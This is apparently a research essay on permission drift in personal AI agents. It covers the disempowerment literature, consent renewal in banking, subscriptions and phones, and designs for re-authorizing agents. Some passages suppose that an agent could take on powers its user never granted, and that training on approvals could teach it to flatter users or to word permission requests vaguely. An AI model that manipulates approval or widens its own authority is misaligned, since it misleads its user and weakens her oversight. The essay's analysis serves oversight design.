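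Kulveit and colleagues expect that once AI handles much of social and cultural life, going without it will become hard, much as it is now hard to deal with the legal system without a lawyer. If a user's friends all have agents that settle a dinner date within minutes, she may be the last to hear about it when she answers by hand. She may also have accepted more meetings because her agent manages them, so switching it off would leave her with more work than she had before she installed it. A decision point requires that she can refuse easily, but refusing can become hard over a year even if the company never changes the settings.

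Dependence also makes failures worse. According to a presentation for NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, partly because people lose track of the situation. The user might cope easily if her agent stopped sending morning summaries, but she would struggle much more if it stopped managing her calendar and she no longer knew what it had promised to whom.

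Skills may fade too. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in abilities that they think AI will take over. This isn't always harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with GPS who can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't been disempowered. It argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. The calendar user can safely forget how to set up a recurring event. Losing track of which clients she keeps putting off is more serious, because she needs that knowledge to judge the agent's work.

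An agent's choices may also change what its user wants. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them, and an agent that manages a calendar could do the same. Suppose it starts keeping Friday afternoons free in November because of a passing remark. By March, the user may have built her week around them and sincerely want to keep them, but the agent helped create that preference. This isn't necessarily bad, since friends and jobs also change what people want, but her approval in March is poor evidence that she wanted the free afternoons in November.

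### What the conversations show

Sharma and colleagues provide some of the only large-scale evidence on these questions. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could lead a person to false beliefs, value judgments that weren't really her own, or actions that didn't fit her values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they could rarely tell from a transcript whether the harm occurred.

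The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. This difference is another reason not to rely too heavily on the Claude Code findings. People's trust in agents is best documented in programming, where this problem also seems rarest, but a personal agent spends much of its time on its user's relations with other people.

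A few people regretted what they had delegated. They had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs of such misaligned action in 0.018% of conversations. They think the true rate is probably higher, because many people who regret a message won't return to tell the chatbot.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were well below average when a conversation showed signs that the user had already acted against their own values. People may therefore like an exchange that takes a decision out of their hands and object only once they see the result, so a user who is pleased with their agent may not have seen the result yet.

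The study covers single chats, though, so it can't show whether anyone became more dependent over time or whether agents have the same effect. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so it isn't an independent test of that paper's ideas. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why, and the kinds of users leaving ratings may have changed.

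### Replies to the gradual argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* has drawn several objections. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI may be a very good outcome if the AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it serves people's interests, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, and that people will copy those who visibly do well by using AI in ways that help them flourish.

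Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out resistance, such as political conflict and changes in public attitudes. Many users objected as soon as Claude's email connector could reply to emails, which supports this criticism.

These arguments are stronger for society than for one user. People objected to the email replies because Anthropic announced the change and journalists reported it. Nobody announced that the calendar agent had begun to treat a remark about Fridays as a rule. A gradual change gives the user time to respond only if she notices it, and she can't easily copy people who use their agents well if she doesn't know what those agents are allowed to do.

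The objection that a good AI may decide well is harder to answer. If the agent answers invitations better than its user did, she may be better off by her own standards. That is a good reason not to treat every decision the agent takes over as a loss, even one she never authorized.

Agents that serve their own users well might still leave users worse off as a group. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the original paper tentatively argued that even perfectly loyal personal agents wouldn't necessarily solve collective problems. For example, if every agent makes meetings effortless to arrange, everyone may end up with more meetings than they want.

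### Who gains when permissions grow

Agent makers usually gain from wider access because it makes the product more useful and harder to leave. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, although sceptical overall, describes a possible future in which sellers offer subtly addictive AI that flatters its users, and keep finding ways for people to hand over more control because customers want this.

Makers also tend to describe limited delegation as a shortfall. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" to mean that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar case, according to The Decoder. They may well be right about coding, but a company that believes its customers delegate too little will be inclined to count each new permission as earned trust. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy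 for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design choice and needn't follow from capability, so a company could build a very capable agent that still asks before taking on a new kind of task.

Training could give the agent a similar bias. Developers often train models on people's ratings, which can teach a model to agree with people or flatter them even when that makes its answers less accurate. Suppose a company also rewarded its agent whenever a user approved a proposal. "Move this call, and others like it?" would probably get more approvals than "May I move any of your meetings from now on?", so training would favor the vaguer question. The agent might also learn to ask when people are in a hurry. It could learn these habits without intending to deceive anyone, because training would reinforce whatever gets approval.

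This remains a prediction. Sharma and colleagues ran a related test on a preference model, a program used in training to score answers by what people tend to like. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and let the preference model pick the best. The share of disempowering answers didn't change much, so the preference model neither encouraged nor prevented them. The test used chat responses, not permission requests. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on people's long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction. For an agent, that could mean rewarding a proposal only if the user still approves of it after seeing what the permission allowed.

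### Testing a permission for drift

Since a user may be content whether the agent's authority came from earned trust or from drift, it makes sense to test each permission separately. A user or reviewer can begin by asking whether the trust followed evidence about that kind of action. Months of good rescheduling are a reason to trust the agent with rescheduling, but not with answering invitations. The user must also have looked at the evidence, because someone who never checks the agent's work learns little from a year without mistakes worth complaining about.

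The user should also be able to say what the agent may do. She can list its permissions from memory and compare the list with her permission record. Small omissions don't matter much, as few employers could list everything their assistant is allowed to do. Leaving out a power that affects other people or her money is more serious, because she can't supervise a power she doesn't know the agent has.

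Finally, she can imagine that the permission is off and ask whether she would turn it on after seeing its full scope. This removes some of the advantage a permission has just because it already exists. The table gives a hypothetical example in which she applies all of these tests to five of her permissions on 1 April.

| Permission | Evidence she has seen | Could she state it? | Would she grant it again? |
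|---|---|---|---|
| Read her email | Nine months of useful summaries | Yes | Yes |
| Move meetings | One call before the tap, many since | Partly, she thought it covered only calls | Yes, for routine meetings |
| Answer invitations | None before the update, a few replies since | Yes | Only to accept them |
| Keep Friday afternoons free | None | No | Not if a client asks |
| Use sites open in her browser | One parking permit | No | No |

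The permission to read email easily passes the tests. The permission to move meetings began as drift, because she had approved moving only one call, but she has since seen enough to justify most of it. Later experience can give her a good reason to keep a permission without showing that she decided to grant it in August. She could now make that decision properly, and would probably choose a narrower scope. The last two permissions look like drift on every test.

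Dependence can distort the last answer. The user might say she would let the agent answer invitations again only because she can't face doing it herself or no longer remembers how she used to choose. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* notes that returning control to a person from time to time can prevent the decline in monitoring. The user could check her answer in a similar way, by replying to her own invitations for a week before she decides. She would find out how much work the agent saves her and whether she would have given the same replies as the agent.

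## What happened where renewal was forced

Answering her own invitations for a week would make the calendar user decide again about one permission, but she would have to think of doing it. Regulators, software companies and employers have sometimes required **re-authorization** from all users at once, meaning that each user had to decide afresh whether a standing permission continues. Some of these schemes also use **lapse on silence**, which ends a permission unless the user renews it.

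Forced renewal should end the permissions people no longer want and keep the ones they do. Most published results count only how many permissions ended, without separating the unwanted ones from those people still wanted.

### Bank connections that expired every 90 days

Open banking lets customers give an outside service, such as a budgeting app, access to their bank accounts. Under European rules that Britain also adopted, customers had to confirm this access every 90 days for each service and each bank, using two security credentials each time, according to Finextra's *FCA's amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect*. Someone who connected one app to accounts at three banks would have to do this about twelve times a year. If they missed a confirmation, the app lost access to that account.

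The rule served mainly as a security check. Two credentials show that the right person is present, but not whether she still wants the app. A customer who didn't complete the check might have lost interest, overlooked an email or forgotten a password.

Curinos' *FCA to overturn 90-day Open Banking quagmire* mentions claims by firms opposed to the rule that half of users dropped off, but it doesn't name the firms or explain how they counted. British officials also criticized the rule, without giving a figure. Curinos reports that the Competition and Markets Authority, which had promoted open banking, said the rule was cutting people and small businesses off from valuable services. The government's business department said the rule "appears to cause attrition even among engaged consumers".

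The department's remark is more useful than the 50% figure, because it concerns people who were using the service and probably wanted to keep it. Even if half of all users did disconnect, the rule might have helped some of them. A person who tried a budgeting app for a week and forgot about it is better off if the app stops reading her bank statements. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the lost connections were ones that customers missed.

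Competition was another complaint. *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper*, a critic's submission to the European Banking Authority, argued that the rule disconnected only outside services and never the banks. A customer who didn't renew access could lose an independent app while her bank's own app kept working.

### Britain changed the question and the EU changed the interval

In November 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, replaced the check at the bank. OBIE's *FCA publishes changes to 90-day reauthentication rules* (2021) explains that customers would instead reconfirm their consent with the outside service. They still had to do so every 90 days, but Finextra describes the new step as picking "yes" or "no". The customer with three banks could now answer in the app she was already using, without going back to each bank.

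This is closer to a decision about the permission, because the customer says whether she wants the access to continue. It also removed much of the work that had made people give up. But a yes-or-no question that comes back every three months is easy to answer out of habit. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which represents consumers' interests to the FCA, had asked for clear messages so that people would understand what they were consenting to, with whom and for what purpose, and a bare "yes" button wouldn't do much to meet that request.

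Hogan Lovells' *SCA-RTS* notes that the FCA's change let banks keep the old check, although the FCA strongly encouraged them to drop it. A customer whose bank kept the check would have had to both prove her identity to the bank and reconfirm her consent to the app. The exemption covered only account balances and the last 90 days of transactions, and the customer still had to authenticate fully the first time.

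The FCA's *PS21/19* (2021) presented the reform as a way to remove barriers to growth and competition. That is a legitimate aim, but it means the FCA wasn't trying to count the forgotten connections the old rule had ended. The reform probably saved many wanted connections. It may also have saved some unwanted ones, because tapping "yes" takes so little thought.

The EU kept the check at the bank and made it less frequent. Since July 2023, banks there have had to allow a connected service 180 days between full authentications, and can no longer require one every 90 days. This halves the number of times a customer can lose a connection by accident. But the check is no better at showing whether she wants the connection, and an app she has forgotten can now read her account for twice as long.

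### Yearly limits in Australia and the United States

In Australia, an individual's consent to share banking data lasts at most twelve months. The service receiving the data must remind her roughly every 90 days that her consent is still active. She can ignore these reminders without losing the service, but to keep it she must renew her consent before the twelve months end. Since 2023, business customers have been able to consent for up to seven years. There is little evidence on how many Australians lose a service they wanted to keep when the twelve months run out.

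The American rule has a similar limit. Under *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations*, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a service may collect a consumer's financial data for at most a year after her latest authorization. To continue, it must obtain a new authorization by the anniversary, and it may ask for one only "in a reasonable manner".

The rule is unusually precise about what happens if the consumer doesn't renew. The service must stop collecting her data, and it must stop using or keeping what it already has unless it still reasonably needs that data to provide the product she requested. This addresses the problem Instinct's users had when disconnecting an email account left copies of the emails behind. The exception could be wide, though. A budgeting app might argue that it needs five years of old transactions to draw a chart, even if it can't collect new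 ones.

The consumer can also ask what categories of data the service has collected, why it collected them and which companies received them. She could make a much better decision about renewal with those answers, but the service only has to provide them if she asks, and she may well renew without doing so.

The CFPB finalized this rule in October 2024, but a federal court in Kentucky blocked it a year later. Orrick's *District court halts CFPB from enforcing Section 1033 rule* (2025) reports that the court delayed the compliance dates until the CFPB finished reconsidering the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026), the rule was still in the federal code in June 2026, but the CFPB couldn't enforce it. State officials might argue that they can still enforce it, because the injunction binds only the CFPB.

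The CFPB has since drafted a replacement. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026), the draft had gone to the White House for review by early August, but its contents weren't yet public. It is therefore unclear whether the one-year limit will survive. The limit can serve as a model for drafting similar rules, but there are no results to report because it never came into force as planned.

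Time limits are also hard to enforce when a service logs in with the customer's own username and password, a method called screen scraping that many American services still use. A bank can set a dedicated connection to expire, but a password works until somebody changes it, so the customer has to trust the service to stop using it. The calendar user's supermarket login has the same weakness.

### Subscriptions when the payment card changed

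The best measurements come from subscriptions, where no regulator planned the test. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) studies what happens when a customer's payment card expires or goes missing. A subscription normally renews if the customer does nothing, but after her card is replaced, it usually ends unless she gives the seller the new details.

Card expiry is useful evidence because its timing has nothing to do with how much someone likes a newspaper. If everyone who kept paying wanted the subscription, most would enter their new card details and the number of subscribers would fall about as fast as usual. A sharp fall suggests that many had been paying without having decided to.

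The researchers had records from a large American card network covering August 2017 to December 2021. They picked ten big subscription services, including entertainment, home security, retail goods and newspapers, but their agreement with the network kept the names secret. They used account numbers to link each old card to its replacement. They selected subscriptions whose card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up and followed them for about two years. They dropped the first month, which behaved like a trial period, and were left with 635,021 subscriptions.

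In an ordinary month, the average service lost about two of every 100 original subscribers. Around a card replacement, it lost about eight a month for two months, or about 16 in total instead of the expected four. The drop was similar whether the card changed after 6, 12 or 18 months, so it doesn't seem to reflect people tiring of a service at a particular point.

Einav and colleagues checked whether people had moved the subscription to another card instead of cancelling it by looking at their other purchases. Spending on groceries and petrol returned almost exactly to its earlier level on the new card, so most people hadn't switched to a different card for their spending in general. They could still have moved only their subscriptions, but it is hard to see why so many would.

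Einav and colleagues built a simple model to estimate how much money was involved. Each month, a subscriber who thinks about the subscription cancels if it is worth less to her than its price, and one who doesn't think about it keeps paying. The researchers assumed that all subscribers think about it when their card changes, then estimated how often they think about it in other months by finding the rate that best fitted the data.

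On average, subscribers had an 18% chance of making an active decision in a given month, or about one decision every five or six months. This ranged from about once every two months at one service to less than once every twenty months at another. Inattention raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87% compared with what they would have earned if everyone had paid attention every month, with a range from 14% to 230%. At the service with the largest increase, people stayed for an average of 14.2 months but would have stayed for 3.9 if they had been paying attention.

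The estimate depends on why people didn't cancel. Some may know they are paying for a service they don't use but put off cancelling because the website makes it tedious. The researchers built a second model in which people always pay attention but find it burdensome to change anything. It fitted the data almost as well and gave an even larger increase in revenue, about 120%. They think inattention is probably the stronger cause, but their data can't separate the two.

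People whose subscriptions lapsed may have forgotten about them until the card change reminded them of a charge they didn't want. Or they may have found the paperwork a burden, in which case some may have wanted to stay, but not enough to enter new card details. In *Discussion*, a response to the study, Strulov-Shlain accepts that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers. He considers it unclear how bad this is, and his answer also depends on why they don't cancel.

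About 20% of accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back within the period studied. Some of these people had presumably lost a subscription they wanted. But the figure covers everyone who stopped, including people who cancelled on purpose and returned when a new series came out, so it doesn't measure the share of card-related lapses that were mistakes. Others may have missed the service but not rejoined. Still, it is one of the few figures in any of these fields that are relevant to the loss of permissions people wanted to keep.

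Forced renewal could also protect some people more than others. The fall was sharper among the 1.4% of customers who had taken a cash advance on their card, an expensive way to borrow that the researchers treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. These customers had apparently been paying for more subscriptions they didn't want.

Einav and colleagues then used the models to estimate what would happen if sellers had to obtain an active renewal every six months. Even renewals this infrequent would cut the extra revenue from inattention by 45%, or by 48% in the second model. The simulations hold prices and sign-ups fixed, but in practice a seller might raise its prices to make up for lost customers.

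People may also sign up more readily if they know the arrangement will end unless they renew it. Einav and colleagues describe a field experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain in which a European newspaper made some offers that renewed automatically and others that ended automatically. Fewer people took the automatically renewing offers, which suggests that people partly foresaw their own inertia. Similarly, a person who hesitates to give an agent access to her email might agree if she knew the access would end automatically.

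The size of the effect doesn't transfer directly to agents. Unlike a subscription, a permission doesn't appear on a bank statement every month. But an unwanted permission may never do any harm, whereas an unwanted subscription always costs money.

### Phones that remove or question old permissions

In 2020, Android 11 introduced a feature that withdraws an app's access to things like location and contacts if the user hasn't opened it for a few months, then notifies the user. If the user opens the app again, it can request access again. Google later extended the feature to phones running older versions of Android.

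A permission removed by mistake is easy to restore. A person who uses a hiking app only in summer may lose its location permission over the winter, but she will see the request again on her first walk, when she knows why the app needs it. Automatic removal of permissions works less well for apps that are useful without being opened. An app that alerts parents to a child's whereabouts may run in the background for a year, so Google lets users exempt individual apps.

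A personal agent is the extreme case of such an app, since it uses permissions while nobody is looking. If Android's rule applied to the calendar user's record with a three-month limit, it would remove two of the nine permissions she never decided on: access to her files and notes, and access to her supermarket account. It would not remove the outdated Lisbon fare search, because the agent still runs it every morning.

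Apple reminds people of a permission instead of forcing them to renew it. Since iOS 13, released in 2019, iPhones have occasionally told their owners that an app is using their location in the background and shown a map of the places the app has recorded. The permission continues unless the owner restricts it to times when she is using the app.

Location data companies reported steep falls in background tracking after the release. They had commercial reasons to object to the change, and their customers weren't a random sample of iPhone owners. Apple also removed the option of constant access from an app's first location prompt in the same release, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the map. The idea that the map contributed is at least consistent with the small Android experiment described earlier, in which most people reviewed their permissions after learning how often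 apps had used them.

The map also makes the permission concrete. People may know that an app has "background location" and still be surprised to see their doctor's street. Someone who finds the map unremarkable can keep the permission with a better idea of what it involves.

### Managers who review their staff's access

Employers were asking people to renew permissions long before phone makers did. An employee who moves from payroll to marketing often keeps her access to payroll records, and after a few such moves she can open far more than her job requires. Many organizations therefore periodically send managers a list of what each person can access and tell them to approve or revoke every item. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, requires such a review at least every six months.

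The usual complaint about these reviews is that managers approve everything, which security staff call rubber-stamping. Reliable figures are hard to find, partly because companies that sell review software have an interest in describing the problem as severe. But the complaint is believable given how the task is set up.

Suppose a manager has to review forty permissions for each of twelve staff, which makes 480 decisions. At eight seconds per decision, about what Yan's participants spent on each of an assistant's actions, the review would take over an hour, and eight seconds isn't long enough to find out what "FIN_RPT_02" opens. A colleague will soon complain if she revokes something he needs, but probably nothing will happen if she approves something he doesn't. Selecting all 480 and pressing "approve" is a sensible response to those incentives, even though it defeats the purpose of the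 review.

Such a review can keep nearly every wanted permission but end very few unwanted ones. It can also make matters worse, because the organization now has a record that a manager approved each permission in March, which an auditor may mistake for a decision.

Microsoft's review software lets an administrator choose whether access continues, ends, or follows a recommendation when the reviewer doesn't respond. The recommendation is based largely on whether the employee has signed in recently. Ending access when a manager doesn't respond pressures her to answer, but it doesn't make her read the list. If she has 480 items and a deadline, that pressure may give her another reason to approve them all.

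The calendar user's review would be easier in some ways. She has twelve permissions, and they concern her own life, so she doesn't have to guess what somebody else needs. But she has less reason to be strict than a manager, since nobody audits her.

### What silence does and what people learn

These cases differ in what happens if a person doesn't answer and in whether the question gives her any new information. The table compares them on both and shows what is known about the permissions that ended.

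| Case | If she does nothing | What she learns when asked | Wanted permissions lost | Unwanted permissions ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank check every 90 days | Access stops | Very little | Officials reported losses among engaged users | Not measured separately |
| British reconfirmation | Access should stop | Which service wants to continue | Probably fewer than before | Probably some, fewer if people tap "yes" from habit |
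| Replaced payment card | Subscription usually ends | That she is still paying | Some, since a fifth of all lapsed accounts returned | Probably many |
| Unused Android app | Permission ends | That she hasn't used the app | Few, except for background apps | Only idle ones |
| iPhone location map | Permission continues | Where the app has tracked her | Few | Possibly many, but other changes came at the same time |
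| Staff access review | Depends on the employer | Often only the permission's name | Few if access continues | Few if the manager approves in bulk |

With both the bank check and the replaced card, the arrangement ends unless the customer makes some effort to keep it, and many arrangements end. Yet British officials described the first as people losing services they valued, while Einav and colleagues treat the second largely as people escaping charges they didn't want. Both readings are plausible, since a budgeting app may be free and useful every day, while a forgotten subscription costs money every month. But we can't tell from a fall in numbers which reading is right, and both almost certainly apply to some people in each group.

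The same figure can support either side, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people have given an app some permission, which 70 of them want it to have and 30 don't. If the permission lapses unless renewed, perhaps 56 of the 70 renew it, and three of the 30 renew it without thinking. The lapse then ends 27 unwanted permissions and 14 wanted ones. The company can complain that it lost the permission from 41% of its users, and the regulator can reply that about two-thirds of them didn't want to give it.

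If the permission instead continued when people didn't respond, none of the 70 would lose it by accident, but perhaps only six of the 30 would switch it off. Letting it lapse therefore ends 21 more unwanted permissions, but also 14 wanted ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. The hiker can restore her location permission in a second, but a sole trader whose accounting software loses its bank connection in the week her tax return is due might reasonably prefer to let a few forgotten apps keep their access.

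Better information could improve both numbers by giving people who want the permission a reason to renew it and others a reason to let it lapse. None of these cases tests this properly. Apple's map is the most informative renewal screen, but the permission continues if the user doesn't respond. The bank check had the strictest rule for people who didn't respond, but it gave customers almost no information to base a decision on. A better test would randomly vary both the information shown and what happens when people don't respond, then ask them a month later whether they missed a permission they had lost or regretted one they had kept.

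## Designing re-authorization for a personal agent

The calendar user's permissions could easily remain in force after she stops wanting them, because little in current agent software would prompt her to reconsider them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep running, found ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them as circumstances change, let them expire, or audit whether an action relied on a permission that was still valid. Michael and Roesner found that most commercial agents let users edit or revoke earlier permissions, while few research systems do. Even with that option, users have to think of reviewing their permissions themselves.

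### Renewing a credential without asking the user

Many technical proposals that resemble re-authorization renew only a **credential**, the digital proof that lets an agent into a service. Software can replace a credential every hour without the user knowing.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a framework called AgentBound, in which the owner signs a standing delegation that names the agent and sets the most it may do, how often it runs and a firm expiry date. The agent can't act on this delegation directly. Each time it starts work, the system issues a narrower permission that soon expires, which limits the damage from a stolen credential. The system also fetches the owner's latest rules, so a change she made last night applies this morning. But if the calendar user signed a one-year delegation for an agent that runs daily, the system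 would issue 365 permissions based on one decision. Kaul and colleagues haven't yet reported test results.

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes that a person set a ceiling on an agent's authority. When the agent's model, instructions, tools or memory change, or when outside conditions do, software checks whether the evidence justifying the agent's current authority still applies, then narrows or widens that authority within the ceiling. Shajari tested this with a simulated trading system. For the calendar user, the software could stop a new model from declining invitations until the company had tested the model. But the ceiling can also become outdated, and if an "Always allow" tap had set it, the software would keep enforcing a limit she had never considered.

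*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes combining automatic checks with human ones. An agent would keep its access only while it maintains its trust scores, and a sudden drop or suspicious behaviour would automatically cancel its credentials. For high-stakes work, the agent would get access only for the immediate task, with human approval where appropriate. When agents pass work along a chain, an agent that doesn't accept full liability for what follows would have to stop and ask the person for updated authority.

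In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), the user signs a token that identifies her and her agent and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires or how to revoke it. A replacement token would be a new decision if she read and signed it herself, but not if her software signed it in the background.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's paper proposes that an outside body issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer must renew the certificate when the agent's specifications or surroundings change. Renewal means someone judges the agent again, but a certifier can't know whether a particular user wants the agent to answer her invitations. In *Anumati* (2026), the agent itself consents to a service's rules, and consents again when they change. *Access Control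 for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) would require fresh human approval for effects that nobody can undo.

| Proposal | What sets off a renewal or check | Who decides again |
|---|---|---|
| Kaul and colleagues | Each cycle of work | Nobody, until the delegation expires |
| Shajari | A change in the agent or its conditions | Software, below a ceiling that a person set |
| Tomašev and colleagues, automatic revocation | A drop in trust scores or suspicious behaviour | Software |
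| Tomašev and colleagues, high-stakes access | Each task | A person, where the system requires approval |
| South and colleagues | Expiry of the token | The user, if she reads and signs a new one |
| Knight First Amendment Institute | A change in the agent or its surroundings | An outside certifier |
| *Anumati* | New rules at the service | The agent |
| Wei and Xiong | An effect that nobody can undo | A person |

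The automatic methods, such as short-lived credentials, can make an agent safer. But a company that used only those methods could truthfully say it renews every permission daily, even if its users had decided nothing since set-up. Re-authorization must also include a question to the user, and the six steps below are one way to design it.

### 1. List every standing permission

Re-authorization naturally starts with a record of the agent's permissions. If a company compiles this record from the agent's settings page, the record may omit saved logins and remarks stored in the agent's memory.

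*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a better source for a list of the agent's permissions. Its system keeps a live map of users, agents, delegations and limits, and checks each request against that map. A delegation can carry conditions, such as an expiry time, that the system tests whenever the agent acts. No person decides again at that point, but a list drawn from the map would show what the agent may do now. The list would still leave out any login that lets the agent bypass the system.

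The company can find some gaps in the list of permissions by checking it against the agent's past actions. For each action, AgentBound produces a signed receipt that identifies the delegation and the version of the owner's rules behind it. If the calendar agent declined a Friday meeting and no listed permission covered this, the list would be incomplete. Receipts can't show permissions the agent has never used, so the company also needs to check the settings.

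### 2. Group permissions by harm and reversibility

A personal agent should request permission differently for reading a calendar than for emailing a client. Wei and Xiong rank an agent's effects from reads, to changes that someone can reverse with some effort, to irreversible effects such as disclosures and payments. Standing permissions may cover only reads and reversible changes.

Applied strictly, this rule would bring back an approval prompt for every email, and users would again become habituated to the prompts. A designer can avoid this by also considering how much harm a mistake would do, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest. An email to a plumber and an email to a client are equally impossible to unsend, but a mistake in the one to the client is likely to do more harm. The user might therefore give the agent standing permission to write to tradespeople and ask it to check before writing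 to clients.

Reading can also do more harm than its rank suggests. When an agent that runs in a company's cloud reads a file, it may copy the file to that cloud, and Wei and Xiong themselves treat sending data to the cloud as a disclosure that needs permission.

Software can help sort an agent's tools by their consequences. Yan built a program that does this using only the tools' names, descriptions and expected inputs. On 100 previously unseen tools, its labels matched those of human reviewers 90% of the time for the main action, but only 69% of the time for the full set of actions. The test included ambiguous and high-stakes tools by design, so it was harder than everyday use. The program is accurate enough to propose a grouping, but a person at the company should check any tool that might send, spend or delete.

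### 3. Choose what triggers a new decision

A fixed date is the simplest trigger for re-authorization. It is also the only one sure to prompt a review of a permission that is in regular use and hasn't changed, such as the calendar agent's permission to move meetings. But the user may be asked when nothing has happened to make her reconsider, so she may answer from habit.

Disuse is a good reason to end a permission because the user loses little if the company mistakenly ends one she still wants. The company should measure the user's interest as well as the agent's activity. For example, it could count how often she opens the results of the daily Lisbon fare search, and it would probably find that she stopped long ago.

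When the scope widens, the company has a strong reason to ask the user again, because it knows exactly what has changed. Wei and Xiong propose signed descriptions of the effects each tool can have, and checking authorization again whenever a new version differs. A tool that starts forwarding data to another company would trigger the check even if its name stayed the same. If the new effect goes beyond what the user agreed to, the company should ask her about it.

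An agent may need to ask the user before taking a new kind of action, even if the company hasn't changed anything. In some incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, permissions stayed available after the original conditions had changed, although the user had granted nothing further. The calendar agent might therefore ask before it declines an invitation for the first time, or before it first moves a meeting with someone the user has never met. It is hard to define "new" without making every meeting a special case. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related actions into one clearly limited request. If the user has approved moving routine calls, the agent needn't ask before moving the next one.

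A change of model is harder for the user to judge. *Anumati* records a fingerprint of the agent's model, tools and settings with each consent, because the model that consented may not be the one that acts. A service can require new consent after any change or only after a new version. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) also ties an agent's identity to its model.

Asking the user to approve every new model would interrupt her often and be almost useless, since she can't tell from a model's name how it will treat her clients. The company could instead run the new model on last month's invitations, without sending any replies, and show her how the results differ. If the old model declined five invitations and the new one would have declined 14, she can decide whether to allow the change.

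### 4. Choose what silence does

If the user doesn't answer a re-authorization request, the permission can continue, end or shrink. Shrinking it is often the best compromise between keeping forgotten permissions and losing wanted ones, because many permissions have a more limited version. An agent that is no longer allowed to send email can still write drafts, and one that is no longer allowed to answer invitations can still suggest replies.

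The table applies this to the calendar user's permissions.

| Group | Her permissions | What triggers a question | If she doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching | Calendar, email, files, clash checks, Lisbon fares | Disuse, or access to new kinds of data | Idle permissions end and the others continue with a notice |
| Changes she can mostly undo | Moving meetings | A fixed date, or a new kind of meeting | The agent proposes each change |
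| Effects on other people or her money | Answering invitations, sending replies, keeping Fridays free, the supermarket account | A fixed date, a wider scope or a marked change in behaviour | The agent only drafts or suggests |
| Powers without a clear limit | Low-risk actions in any app, sites open in her browser | Each new app or site | The permission ends |

A company should also confirm that a question reached the user before treating silence as an answer. OAuth, the usual standard for giving one service limited access to another, assumes that the user is present to consent, according to *AI Identity* (2026). A newer standard called CIBA lets a request start on one device and the user approve it on another. An agent working in the cloud overnight could therefore send a question to the user's phone and wait for a reply. But a phone also makes it easy to answer while distracted, such as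 on a train, so questions about standing permissions should wait for a time the user has chosen, unless something urgent depends on them.

### 5. Design the question

A company can show the user a list with every permission already ticked, have her rebuild the list starting from an empty one, or show her a summary of what the agent did. The table shows how the company might ask about answering invitations under each design. The figures are invented.

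| Design | What the screen says |
|---|---|
| Ticked list | "Your agent's permissions are due for renewal." Answer invitations appears as one of twelve ticked boxes above a button marked "Keep all". |
| Blank list | "What may your agent do with invitations?" The choices are nothing, suggest a reply, accept, or accept and decline. None is selected. |
| Activity summary | "Since October your agent has answered 70 invitations without asking you. It declined nine, including two from your biggest client. May it continue?" |

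A pre-ticked list of permissions is the quickest option, and it suits a user who knows what she has allowed and wants to keep it. But it makes renewal the default, so it preserves much of the inertia that re-authorization is supposed to counter. For example, she can renew the agent's permission to answer invitations without learning that this lets it decline them.

Filling in the blank list is an active choice, and the list shows the user which limits are available. But she has to predict what she will want without seeing how the agent has behaved. The group with standing rules in Yan's experiment came closest to testing this design, and it blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's unrequested activity than the group that was asked about every action. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time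 spent writing them.

Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants had approved the other 133 when prompted. Yan studied first-time rules, not renewals, so people who have used an agent for a year might choose "ask" less often. A renewal screen could also show how many prompts "ask me each time" would have produced, such as 70 since October.

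The activity summary is the user's best evidence of how the agent uses its power, but it covers only what the agent has done, and a permission may allow much more. An agent that has accepted only lunch invitations may also be able to accept a speaking engagement in another country. The summary can also mislead if the company reports the 61 invitations the agent accepted but leaves out the nine it declined.

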